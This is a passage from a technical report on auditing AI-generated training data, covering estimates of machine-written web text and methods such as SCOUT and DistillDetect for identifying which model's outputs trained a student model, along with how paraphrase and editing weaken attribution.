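The estimates were close to zero before late 2022, as expected. The share resembling GPT-3.5's style rose and then fell, which makes sense because newer models replaced it. GPT models had the largest influence, though the other models probably had considerable influence too. The estimates are rough, and they show trends more reliably than the exact share of any one model. They fluctuated more when based on 126 very common words instead of 2,741 words, and similarities between the models make it hard to separate their influence.

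### How much of the web and of instruction data is synthetic

The most careful estimate for the web as a whole is in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The team sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. They estimate that about 24% of its pages contained text that a model had written or edited by August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025.

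Visokay and colleagues corrected their count in much the same way as the equation for A and B. To find how often their main detector wrongly flags human text, they ran it on pages archived before 2022, when almost nobody published text by language models. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages, but 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. On labelled test sets, it detected only 36% of machine-written text in languages other than English, so the estimate for mixed-language pages depends much more on the correction.

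They also left a newer detector out of the estimate because it came from the same developer as their main one and tended to miss the same texts, so including it would have counted the same evidence twice. They excluded a test set that the main detector had trained on, because its near-perfect score there would have overstated its sensitivity and made the final estimate about 20% too low.

The share varied widely by language and type of site. It was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages without English. It was about 30% for .com addresses and 6% for .gov and .edu, and it was lowest on the most widely linked sites. A developer who collects training data mainly from well-known English sites will therefore get a different share than the average, and filtering will change it again.

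Other counts that Visokay and colleagues cite are higher, partly because they cover only new English pages. In one, about 35% of the English-language pages newly archived by mid-2025 were machine-written or machine-assisted. In another, by the marketing firm Graphite, nearly half of English articles were mainly AI-generated. All these figures are shares of pages, so a page with one AI-edited paragraph can count as much as a page written entirely by a model.

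These figures don't identify which models wrote the text, because the detectors only test whether a machine was involved. There is often a record of which models wrote instruction data, the prompts and example answers that developers use in supervised fine-tuning. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the origins of such datasets as relatively well known, and says that more and more of them are synthetic. The data for Stanford's Alpaca model, for example, came from GPT-3.5. Datasets with a known source would also be good for testing an auditor's method, since the auditor could mix them in known proportions and check the estimates against those proportions.

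### Screening data and testing what people build from it

Sometimes a developer only wants to know whether a collection is suspicious enough to investigate. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) gives a whole corpus one score, without using any samples from the models that may have written it. The score combines the variety of the vocabulary, how quickly rare phrases die out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Synthetic text should have less variety, fewer rare phrases and less disagreement. The score is the distance from typical human text,

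$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

where $f$ holds the three measurements for the corpus, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are their averages and covariances in a reference sample of human text. Dividing by the covariance keeps two measurements that move together from counting twice.

The evidence for the score is thin. In the main test, Myakala and colleagues made 36 collections of 20 documents each by mixing human sentences with repetitive templates they wrote themselves. The score's rank correlation with the share of templates was 0.93, but vocabulary variety alone did better, at 0.97. Repetitive templates are easy for a vocabulary measure to detect, and fluent text from a modern model might not be.

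SynthSentry's threshold was meant to wrongly flag 5% of human documents. When calibrated on the same 15 documents that had defined normal text, it flagged 21% of the legal, clinical and encyclopedic documents. When calibrated on a separate pool of 100 documents, it flagged between 4% and 7% in every category. However, most of those documents came from templates too. Real human writing varies more, and the study didn't include text by people using a second language, whose narrower vocabulary could trigger false alarms. SynthSentry also doesn't estimate the synthetic share or name a source model.

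Sometimes an auditor can't see the dataset, only something a developer made from it. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of synthetic data in charts, small classifiers, and text summarizers. To test a classifier, the auditor trains some reference classifiers on human text only and others on text that is partly or wholly synthetic. The auditor then gives each of them 200 machine-written texts and measures its average confidence in the right label. Classifiers trained on synthetic text tend to be more confident, so the auditor picks the threshold that best separates the two groups and applies it to the suspect classifier.

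The method was right for 86.8% of classifiers on average, and a similar method was right for 88.0% of summarizers. An image classifier applied to scatter plots of the data was right 96.6% of the time. Querying the suspect classifiers with human text was right 93.2% of the time when their training data was entirely synthetic, but only 67.5% of the time when it was a mixture. Accuracy hardly dropped with machine-written queries.

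With access to the classifiers' weights, Wu and colleagues also identified, with 94.5% accuracy, which of four models had generated the training data. These were movie-review classifiers trained only on synthetic text from one model, so a mixture would probably be harder to identify. The tests also used equal numbers of classifiers trained with and without synthetic data. If only one classifier in ten had been trained on synthetic data, and the 86.8% accuracy applied equally to both groups, 58% of those flagged would be false positives. The team did not test large language models because it lacked the resources to train the reference models, so auditing large language models takes other methods.

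### Steps in an audit

The auditor should first decide whether to count texts or tokens, because the two can give different shares. If model A wrote 40% of the answers in a dataset, and its answers are twice as long as the others, it wrote 57% of the tokens.

The auditor should next deduplicate the dataset and classify each distinct answer once, because fifty copies of one answer are a single piece of evidence about who wrote it. The auditor should still record the number of copies and use it as a weight, because the developer's model trained on all fifty. The auditor can then draw a random sample from each part of the dataset, such as each language, type of task and source file. It's better to sample prompts than single answers, because this keeps related answers together.

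To calibrate the method, the auditor should have every candidate model answer the sampled prompts, then clean and filter the answers the same way as the dataset, as far as the auditor knows that process. The auditor uses some of these answers to train the classifier, some to measure its error rates, and the rest to build test mixtures with known shares from each model. At least one mixture should contain nothing by the main suspect. If the method reports that the suspect wrote 4% of that mixture, an estimate of 3% for the real dataset is not evidence that the suspect wrote any of it.

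The auditor can compute an interval with the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on new samples drawn from the data at random, with replacement. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. Each round should draw whole prompts rather than single answers, and should redraw the calibration texts too, or the interval will be too narrow. The interval of Visokay and colleagues may also be too narrow, because their model accounts for the similarity between pages of the same website only through a few shared traits.

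Finally, the auditor should allow for text from outside the candidate pool. Suppose the classifier can abstain, and does so on 5% of texts by the candidate models but on 20% of the dataset. Something outside the pool probably wrote part of the dataset, but the estimate of how much depends on how often the classifier abstains on that source's texts. Bitton and colleagues' classifiers abstained on every text by Grok-1 but on only 25.7% of texts by DeepSeek-R1. If the classifier abstains on the unknown source as often as theirs did on Grok-1, that source wrote about 16% of the dataset. At the rate for R1, it wrote about 72%. The auditor should report that whole range unless they can find samples from the missing source.

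## Finding which model's outputs trained another model

An auditor tries to find which candidate model's outputs trained a student model by giving the student and every candidate the same prompts. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) posed the same multiple-choice problem for image models.

The better methods test whether the student model's text is closer to a candidate's than it would be if the student had never learned from that candidate. Picking the candidate with the most similar text works poorly because the student keeps stylistic traits from its base model, and some candidates write so conventionally that almost any text looks close to theirs. The methods estimate the expected closeness in different ways, depending on how much access the auditor has.

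### Comparing answers directly

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each on the answers of one of five open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. The tasks were summarizing, answering questions and following general instructions. The team then tried to identify which model each copy had learned from, using the copy's own answers.

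Comparing a student model's outputs directly with those of possible teachers was barely better than guessing at identifying the real teacher. One student had learned from Llama 3 8B, but on a question-answering dataset its word counts were slightly closer to those of Llama 3 70B and Mixtral (a similarity of 0.56 for both, against 0.54 for Llama 3 8B). Across all the teachers, similarity scores had an average AUC of 0.52. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a true match above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing.

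The team also tried to identify the teacher by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. This was unreliable because teachers often didn't assign low perplexity to their own students' text. Gemma 2, for example, assigned high perplexity to summaries by the student it had taught.

Sentence structure worked better. The researchers replaced the words with part-of-speech tags and found the 50 most common sequences of four tags in the teachers' text. They trained a logistic regression to identify a teacher from which of these sequences appeared in its answers, and applied it to the students' answers. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 71% on seven datasets, against 20% for guessing. A similar classifier that used sequences of words instead of tags was 2 to 13 percentage points worse on six datasets and one point better on the seventh.

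Student models therefore inherit sentence patterns from their teachers, but as Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge, it's hard to say how useful this accuracy is in practice. An auditor can pool many answers from one student, but as with a dataset, that helps only if the classifier's errors are independent. The classifier is also closed-set, meaning it can only choose among the teachers it was trained to recognize.

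### Calibrating against the other candidates

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also starts from part-of-speech n-grams and needs only text. Its method, SCOUT, uses the candidate models to estimate how similar an unrelated model would be to each of them, and it can abstain from naming a source.

The auditor collects answers from the student and every candidate, typically to 200 prompts, and keeps the first 2,000 characters of each answer. The auditor then counts the part-of-speech n-grams of three, four and five tags in each answer $y$ to get a list of counts $\phi(y)$. The average of these lists over all of candidate $T_k$'s answers is that candidate's profile, $\Phi(T_k)$. The profile shows the model's recurring habits, only some of which appear in any single answer.

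Many of these habits are easy to recognize. Llama 3.3 70B puts headings like "Step 2" in its solutions, and Qwen3 8B keeps writing "let me". OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B drops subjects and articles, as in "Need third". In 140 of 200 answers to maths problems, Llama 3 70B wrote that it hoped the answer was correct.

SCOUT then filters out patterns that all the candidates use about equally. For each pattern, it divides the standard deviation of the candidates' rates by their mean, and it discards the 15% of patterns with the lowest values. Suppose four candidates use one pattern 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 times per thousand, and another 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7 times. The value is about 0.04 for the first pattern and 1.4 for the second, so the second is much more useful for telling the candidates apart.

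The distance between the student's answer to prompt $x_i$ and a candidate's profile is

$$\delta_i(S, T_k) = 1 - \cos\big(\phi(S(x_i)),\, \Phi(T_k)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of counts have the same proportions and 0 if they have no pattern in common, so a longer answer isn't automatically farther away.

These raw distances are misleading, because some profiles are close to everyone's text. SCOUT therefore treats the other candidates as if they were suspects and measures their distances to the same profile. Their average distance for prompt $x_i$ is the expected distance $\mu_i(T_k)$, and the standard deviation of their distances over all prompts is the spread $\sigma(T_k)$. The student's score for each candidate is

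$$Z(S, T_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i(S, T_k) - \mu_i(T_k)}{\sigma(T_k)}$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts. The lowest score wins. In an invented example, a student's average distance is 0.40 from candidate A and 0.38 from candidate B, so the raw distances favour B. But other models are typically 0.52 from A, with a spread of 0.04, and 0.39 from B, with a spread of 0.05. A's score is (0.40 − 0.52) / 0.04 = −3.0 and B's is (0.38 − 0.39) / 0.05 = −0.2. The student is about as far from B as any other model would be, but unusually close to A, so SCOUT picks A.

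SCOUT abstains if the winner's lead over the runner-up is below a threshold. In the example the lead is 2.8. The auditor sets the threshold using students whose teachers are known.

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 38 small student models, 19 trained on maths answers and 19 on conversation. The teachers were GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B, and the candidate pool also contained Gemma 3 27B, which had taught none of the students. To succeed, SCOUT had to accept the right teacher on two separate sets of prompts, which it did for 18 of the 19 maths students and 15 of the 19 conversation students. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the pool, SCOUT didn't accept a wrong one on both sets for any student. Some students had a Gemma base model, which could have made Gemma 3 27B look like their teacher.

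No errors in 19 trials is still weak evidence for an accusation. If the trials were independent, that result is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 15% at the usual 95% confidence level.

SCOUT's results also depend on how many patterns it filters out. When it removed 25% of patterns instead of 15%, it accepted a wrong teacher for 13 of the 19 maths students whose real teacher was missing from the pool. When it removed 50%, these errors disappeared again. Removing 10% or 15% worked well in every test, but an auditor with a different pool can't be sure that the same range will work. As with the number of words in Burrows's Delta, it makes sense to try several settings and distrust a verdict that changes with them.

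Changing the temperature at which GPT-OSS-120B wrote the training answers moved the student's margin toward its teacher by only about 0.014 on average, compared with differences of up to 0.19 between teachers. Methods that used only the length of the answers identified some teachers and missed others completely.

### Comparing the student with an earlier checkpoint

If the auditor can also read the probabilities that a student gives to text, they can test directly what its training changed. DistillDetect, which Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, does this with a reference checkpoint. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers lowers the student's loss on those answers and on others like them. DistillDetect therefore collects new answers from each candidate and measures how much better the student predicts them than the reference does:

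$$f = \ell_R - \ell_S$$

where $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the average losses per token under the reference and the student. The candidate with the highest average score is the likeliest teacher.

In an invented example, the reference has a loss of 1.60 on candidate A's answers, and the student has a loss of 1.10. On candidate B's answers, the losses are 1.00 and 0.90. DistillDetect picks A because the student's loss is 0.50 lower than the reference's on A's answers and only 0.10 lower on B's. Raw loss would pick B, because B's text was easy to predict even before the suspected training.

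Rawat and colleagues trained 24 small student models on 1,000 or slightly fewer maths answers, and kept the 19 that scored better than their base models on maths tests. DistillDetect identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Raw likelihood, which doesn't use a reference, never correctly identified Qwen3 8B or GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher. DistillDetect still worked when the researchers gave coding problems to students trained on maths, so the auditor's prompts don't have to match the training data.

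In one student, the researchers could also identify each of the three teachers after only 32 training examples. A small amount of another model's text, included in training by accident, could therefore leave a detectable trace, at least in a small student trained on nothing else in the meantime.

The team also tested DistillDetect on seven public models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. DeepSeek trained six of them, and other researchers trained s1.1-32B. DistillDetect identified R1 as the source for all seven from a pool of ten candidates, which included OpenAI's o1 and o3 and three Claude models.

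DistillDetect needed R1's reasoning to identify R1 as the source. R1's answers to one set of prompts averaged about 5,100 words with the reasoning and 280 without. When the team used only the final answers, DistillDetect did not identify R1 as the source for any of the seven models. This is a serious problem for outside auditors, because commercial services often return only a summary of a model's reasoning. A provider has its own model's full reasoning, so it could run a test that outsiders can't.

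A narrower clue exists for o1 and o3, which use unusually many special characters, such as typographic symbols. Rawat and colleagues replaced each of these characters with its computer code and measured how much a student's loss rose relative to the reference. The rise was between 0.057 and 0.073 in four students that had learned from o1's answers and summarized reasoning, and at most 0.037 in nine models that had probably not learned from o1. Three of those nine, all Gemma 3 models, still showed a statistically significant rise, so an auditor has to consider the size of the effect as well as the p-value.

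#### Choosing a reference and a threshold

The reference should resemble the student before its suspected training, but it doesn't have to be the exact starting point. For students based on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the older Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked just as well as a reference. Base versions of the same models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, failed completely when the teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, presumably because they made much of the ordinary effect of instruction training look like distillation.

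Unusual prompts also make the teacher harder to identify. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer in a special format and trained four students on those answers. DistillDetect identified the teacher for only two of them. It identified the teacher for three when the researchers first showed the candidates a few of the student's answers, so that they would write in a similar format.

DistillDetect names a candidate as the teacher only if the same candidate wins on two sets of prompts and its lead is significantly above a threshold on both. The threshold is the weakest part of the method. Rawat and colleagues first chose the value that worked best on the 19 students, which gave the right decision in 85.5% of cases. On the seven public models, the same value was right in only 53.6% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

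They then tested what an auditor needs to know in advance to set the threshold. When they set it using other students of the same teacher, but not the student being tested, 82.9% of decisions were right. When they set it without any of that teacher's students, accuracy fell to 60.5%.

The size of the lead depends much more on the teacher than on the student. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 8B, which write out their reasoning, left a strong trace, and DistillDetect detected all 12 of their students. Llama 3.3 70B left a fainter trace, and DistillDetect detected only one of its seven students. A threshold low enough to detect Llama's students would produce false matches for reasoning models. An auditor who suspects a particular teacher should therefore train a few students on that teacher's outputs to learn how large a lead to expect.

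#### How the methods compare

Jang and colleagues ran several methods on their 38 students, setting the thresholds using students with other base models. The table shows each method's successes out of 19 and the number of students for which it accepted a wrong teacher after the real one was removed.

| Method | Maths: right teacher | Maths: wrong teacher accepted | Conversation: right teacher | Conversation: wrong teacher accepted |
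|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| DistillDetect | 11 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 14 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 as judge | 15 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Solar Pro 4 as judge | 15 | 4 | 15 | 5 |

The part-of-speech classifier is the method of Wadhwa and colleagues. The judges are general language models that the researchers asked to pick the teacher.

SCOUT did best even though DistillDetect has access to more information. The comparison may somewhat understate how well DistillDetect works, because Rawat and colleagues detected 13 of their 19 maths students with no false matches in a similar test. SCOUT is less accurate with unfamiliar teachers. When its threshold was set without using any of a teacher's students, it made the right decision in 58 of 76 maths cases, down from 74. It still never accepted a wrong teacher under its two-set rule.

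The auditor can also measure the probability that the candidate teacher assigns to the suspected student's text. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) does this for models that handle images as well as text. It compares the teacher's scores for the suspected student's answers with the teacher's scores for answers by unrelated models, and returns a p-value for the difference. Wadhwa and colleagues tried raw perplexities without such a comparison. Scoring text this way requires the teacher's probabilities, which the provider has but outsiders often don't.

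### Tracing individual sentences

An auditor who has probabilities from the teacher, the student and the student's original version can also see where in an answer the teacher's influence appears. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave distilled models maths and science questions, then measured how probable each sentence of the answers was under all three models. They used the geometric mean of each sentence's token probabilities, so long sentences don't score lower just for being long.

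The sentences fall into four types. A sentence is shared if the teacher, the original student and the distilled student all give it nearly equal probabilities. Otherwise, it comes from the teacher if the teacher gives it a clearly higher probability than the original student does, and from the student if the reverse is true. If the teacher and the original student roughly agree but the distilled student gives it a different probability, usually a higher one, the training boosted a habit that both models already had. The invented probabilities below fit these types if "nearly equal" means within 0.05 and "clearly higher" means by more than 0.1.

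| Type of sentence | Teacher | Original student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| From the teacher | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| From the student | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Boosted | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

Liu and colleagues applied this method to two models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 models and to LIMO-v2, which learned from several teachers. Sentences from the teacher were most common near the start of an answer, where the models analysed the question and planned their approach. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of sentences on average. Much of what a student picks up in distillation is therefore a stronger version of something it could already do, and an auditor could easily mistake it for the teacher's style.

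The finding about early sentences agrees with a result from SCOUT. The first 500 characters of the students' answers, after some clean-up, showed about 92% of the shift toward the teacher that Jang and colleagues measured on 2,000 characters. An auditor may therefore do better with short answers to many prompts than with long answers to a few.

In the DeepSeek models, sentences from the teacher were also more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. Liu and colleagues therefore favoured answers with the most teacher sentences when choosing training data, and the resulting students scored an average of 1.7 to 2.5 points higher on maths tests. One of these students also produced more teacher sentences than a student trained on randomly chosen answers. A developer who selects data this way to get a better student would probably also leave a clearer trace of the teacher.

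This method can't find an unknown teacher on its own. A sentence counts as the teacher's if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the original student does, but a third model might assign it an even higher one. The researchers had to test LIMO-v2's possible teachers one at a time.

### Testing one suspect with query logs

A provider that suspects a company of training on its model's outputs may have logs of the questions that company asked. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, use such logs to test a single accusation without a pool of candidates. They train two groups of shadow models from the same base model on the logged questions. One group learns from the teacher's reasoning, to imitate a guilty suspect, and the other from reference answers that the teacher didn't write, to imitate an innocent one.

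For each question, they measure how well a model predicts the teacher's reasoning, and work out whether the result is more typical of the guilty group or the innocent group. They take the logarithm of this likelihood ratio and add up the logarithms for all the questions to get one score per model. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + m}{M + 1}$$

where $M$ is the number of innocent shadow models and $m$ is the number of those that score at least as high as the suspect.

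The main experiment used Qwen2.5 7B as the teacher, students based on Llama 3.2 3B, 500 questions, and 50 shadow models in each group. Single questions barely distinguished the two groups, with an AUC of at most 0.67. The total scores separated them perfectly, just as a weak classifier becomes reliable over a batch of texts.

With 50 innocent shadow models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. A provider that tested 50 innocent companies at that level would expect to flag about one. Using more shadow models would lower the limit, but training each one would be expensive if the suspect model is large.

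The test also assumes that the logged questions were in the suspect's training data and that the suspect's developer trained it in the same way as the shadow models. None of the innocent models had learned from another reasoning model, so a suspect that learned from a different teacher might also look unlike the innocent group, and the p-value doesn't rule that out. Adding shadow models trained on other teachers' reasoning would make the test more convincing.

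Providers can also prepare for such a test by watermarking their outputs. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tests whether a watermark can reveal, through ordinary queries, that a model was trained on those outputs.

### Whether the trace survives further training

Most of these experiments examine a student straight after distillation, but its developer may train it further or publish it for others to train. To see how further training affects the trace, Jang and colleagues looked at two of the models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and at twelve public models that other groups had built from them. Ten of the twelve had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without more of R1's text, while the other two had been trained on more of it.

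The table shows how many of the twelve each method attributed to R1 when choosing among ten candidates. Two sets of prompts contained maths problems and two contained general conversation.

| Method | Maths: OpenMathInstruct | Maths: s1 | Conversation: OASST1 | Conversation: Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DistillDetect, checkpoint from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
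| DistillDetect, checkpoint from after distillation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 as judge | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Solar Pro 4 as judge | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

SCOUT identified R1 every time and correctly found that the base models from before distillation were not R1's students. Its calibration mattered on conversation prompts, where the raw distances to the same profiles picked R1 for only two of the twelve on one prompt set and one of the twelve on the other. With only five randomly chosen prompts, SCOUT was right for an average of 10.7 of the twelve on OpenMathInstruct and 11.7 on Dolly.

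Even with 200 answers per model, the part-of-speech classifier named the wrong teacher for eleven of the twelve models on each conversation set. Its errors are evidently not independent, so asking the student for more answers wouldn't fix them.

The third row of the table shows what happens when the reference is too recent. If the reference has already learned from R1, comparing it with the student shows only what later training changed. Outsiders may not know when the distillation took place, so they may not know whether their reference is old enough.

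The team also followed thirteen public models through training, using checkpoints their developers had released. The teachers included R1, GPT-4o and GLM-4.6. Every student moved closer to its documented teacher during distillation, and at every later checkpoint it was still closer than it had been before distillation. This test is easier than a real audit because the researchers already knew the teacher and only had to show that the student had moved closer to it.

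Another round of distillation from a different teacher is much more damaging to attribution. Jang and colleagues continued training 18 students on 800 answers from a different teacher, testing each student with both of the other available teachers, for 36 cases in total. SCOUT named the new teacher in 16 cases after 5% of the additional training, in 29 after 10%, and in all 36 from 25% onward. Its attribution did not switch for any student that continued with its original teacher.

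The old teacher's trace also faded. In a further 18 cases, the researchers removed the new teacher from the pool to see whether SCOUT would then identify the old one. It did in all 18 cases after 2% of the additional training, but in only 6 by the end, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates.

A developer could use this to hide where a model's abilities came from, but the model might perform worse. When the new teacher was weaker, judging by the students it had trained, median accuracy on two maths tests fell by about 11 and 14 percentage points. When it was at least as strong, accuracy rose by about 14 points on both. A developer with access to a second good teacher could therefore hide the source and end up with a better model.

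There is also a limit on what any text-only method can recover. Suppose an auditor has to decide which of two training histories a model went through, and considers them equally likely. The auditor's accuracy can be at most

$$\frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 if the two histories lead to the same distribution of answers to 1 if the answers never overlap. If TV is 0.1 for all the answers the auditor collects, even the best possible method is right at most 55% of the time. Jang and colleagues don't show that retraining actually makes the histories this similar, and another method might still find a trace that SCOUT misses. But if SCOUT abstains, or names a different teacher, the suspected teacher may still have trained the student at an earlier stage.

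### Related candidates and several teachers

Changing the candidates can change the answer for the same student. Jang and colleagues tested the seven public students of R1 that DistillDetect had identified. With the original ten candidates, SCOUT named R1 for all seven. They then added the other six students to the candidates for each one, making sixteen, and SCOUT named R1 for only one of the seven. All the other text-only methods also fell to one, while DistillDetect still named R1 for six.

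Students of the same teacher share the habits they learned from it, and may resemble each other more than they resemble the teacher. DistillDetect probably works better here because training lowered the suspect's loss most on the text it learned from. An auditor with only text can drop any candidate known to be a student of another, but then has to report the result as "R1 or a model that learned from it". Developers don't always say what they trained on, so it's also hard to know which candidates to drop.

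Both methods also return at most one teacher, although many models have several. Jang and colleagues measured the traces of two teachers in Dream-7B, a model that starts from masked text and fills it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its instruction data contained answers by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model moved toward both during instruction training and was still closer to both in four later versions. Traces of several teachers can coexist, but SCOUT would return only the teacher with the lowest score.

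An auditor could estimate how much each teacher contributed by training students on mixtures with known shares and measuring how the scores change. These studies didn't test this method, and the scores may not rise in proportion to a teacher's share, since a few dozen examples were enough to identify a single teacher.

One teacher model may also have rewritten another's answers before the student was trained on them. Rawat and colleagues don't know whether DistillDetect would then identify the model that wrote the answers, the one that rewrote them, or neither.

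## How editing, paraphrase and imitation weaken attribution

Text often changes between when a model writes it and when an auditor sees it, mostly through ordinary data processing. A developer may trim answers, strip their formatting, translate them or have another model rephrase them, without thinking about stylistic fingerprints. These changes make attribution less accurate, so failing to find a source is weaker evidence that there isn't one.

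Someone may also rewrite a text to hide which model wrote it. This works if the auditor names any other model or none at all, so the lack of a match doesn't rule a model out as the source. Making a text look like the work of one particular model is harder but does more damage, because the auditor may then accuse a company whose model had nothing to do with the text.

An auditor usually can't tell whether a developer rephrased answers to disguise them or to improve them, since both may produce the same text.

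### Trimming, stripping and paraphrasing

Modarres and colleagues altered their eight models' answers step by step. They first cut 15 words from each end of any answer longer than 50 words, and fewer from shorter ones, which removes many stock openings and closings. Next they removed headings, list markers, bold type and other formatting. Then they put everything in lower case and deleted punctuation, symbols and emoji.

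Separately, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase either about a third of the sentences or the whole answer, without telling it which model had written the text. They also applied the full series of cuts to the paraphrases. They appear to have trained and tested a classifier on each version of the text, so the table shows how much evidence remained for a classifier trained on text altered in the same way. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

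| Text | Layout and length | Grammar and function words | Words and character runs | Meaning embeddings | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Ends trimmed | 48.8% | 58.9% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9% | 56.3% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 71.9% |
| Case and punctuation also removed | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
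| A third of sentences paraphrased | 50.9% | 58.2% | 74.4% | 63.7% | 77.9% |
| Fully paraphrased | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| Fully paraphrased, then trimmed and stripped | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

Trimming and stripping the text lowered the classifier's accuracy by 14.4 percentage points, and full paraphrase lowered it by 9.5. Combining them lowered it by 25.5 points, slightly more than the sum of the separate drops, which suggests that trimming and stripping mostly destroy different evidence than paraphrase does. The classifier achieved 79% of the possible improvement over guessing on unaltered text and 50% on the most heavily altered text.

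Attribution from layout features weakened the most, because removing headings, lists and punctuation leaves little to count except the length of the answer. There are thousands of word features, and removing formatting leaves nearly all of them in place. A paraphraser replaces many words but has to keep the names, numbers, technical terms and examples that the original model included. Some of the surviving evidence therefore comes from the content of the answer rather than its phrasing.

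The embeddings, which are meant to represent content, also lost 15 points from trimming and stripping alone, so they evidently encode form as well as meaning.

The paraphrases were fairly gentle. The researchers told GPT-4o mini to keep the tone, the paragraph and list structure, and roughly the original length, so full paraphrase hardly affected the layout features. A human editor, or a model asked to write in a different tone, might leave much less of the original style.

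Short excerpts and unfamiliar prompts lower accuracy further. With all the alterations applied, accuracy on 50-word excerpts was about 22% when the words came from the beginning or middle of an answer and 27% when they came from the end. When the prompts came from an unfamiliar collection, accuracy on whole answers was 51.1%.

Heavy alteration makes it hard to tell versions of the same model apart. After every alteration, the classifier correctly distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B only 54.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It still separated the Mistral teacher from its student 83.1% of the time, down from over 99%. Accusations that depend on the exact version of a model are therefore among the first that editing undermines.

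### Training the classifier on rewritten text

Sun and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to rewrite answers, which in their study came from five chat models. They trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Text | Right model named |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

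Translation replaces every word, yet the classifier still identified the right model more than 90% of the time, so the models must differ in what they say as well as how they say it. Summarizing removes most of the detail and lowers accuracy, but the choice of main points is still some evidence of which model wrote the original.

Users' formatting requests can weaken attribution even if nobody edits the text afterward. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4% when Sun and colleagues told four open models to answer in plain text, and to 93.0% when they limited answers to one paragraph of at most 100 words.

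These results are encouraging, but only for an auditor who knows how the developer processed the data. The same model rewrote every answer, so its habits appeared equally in all of them, and the classifier had to learn to distinguish the sources by the differences that remained. An auditor who trains a classifier on original answers and then applies it to rewritten ones is in a much worse position.

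### Whose fingerprint a rewritten text carries

In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) tested how paraphrasing affects attribution. They used seven collections of texts, ranging from news to restaurant reviews, written by humans and six models that are now old. They trained classifiers on the original texts and tested them on paraphrases. The best classifier's macro F1 fell from 0.77 on the originals to 0.33 after one paraphrase by ChatGPT. Two more rounds of paraphrasing lowered it only to 0.29.

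The classifier mistakenly attributed most of ChatGPT's paraphrases to ChatGPT, and most paraphrases by Google's PaLM 2 to PaLM 2. When the researchers counted ChatGPT as the author of the texts it had paraphrased, the score dropped by an average of 6.9% from its original level instead of 57.1%. The classifier could not choose Dipper, a program built only for paraphrasing, as an author, and it spread its mistakes about Dipper's paraphrases more evenly over the available authors.

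Tripto and colleagues and Sun and colleagues seem to disagree about whether a fingerprint survives paraphrase. Their different models and classifiers may explain part of the disagreement, but the simplest explanation is that a paraphrased text carries traces of both the model that wrote it and the model that paraphrased it. A classifier trained on original text responds mainly to the paraphraser's style, which is on the surface and matches patterns in its training data, while a classifier trained on paraphrased text can learn to discount that style.

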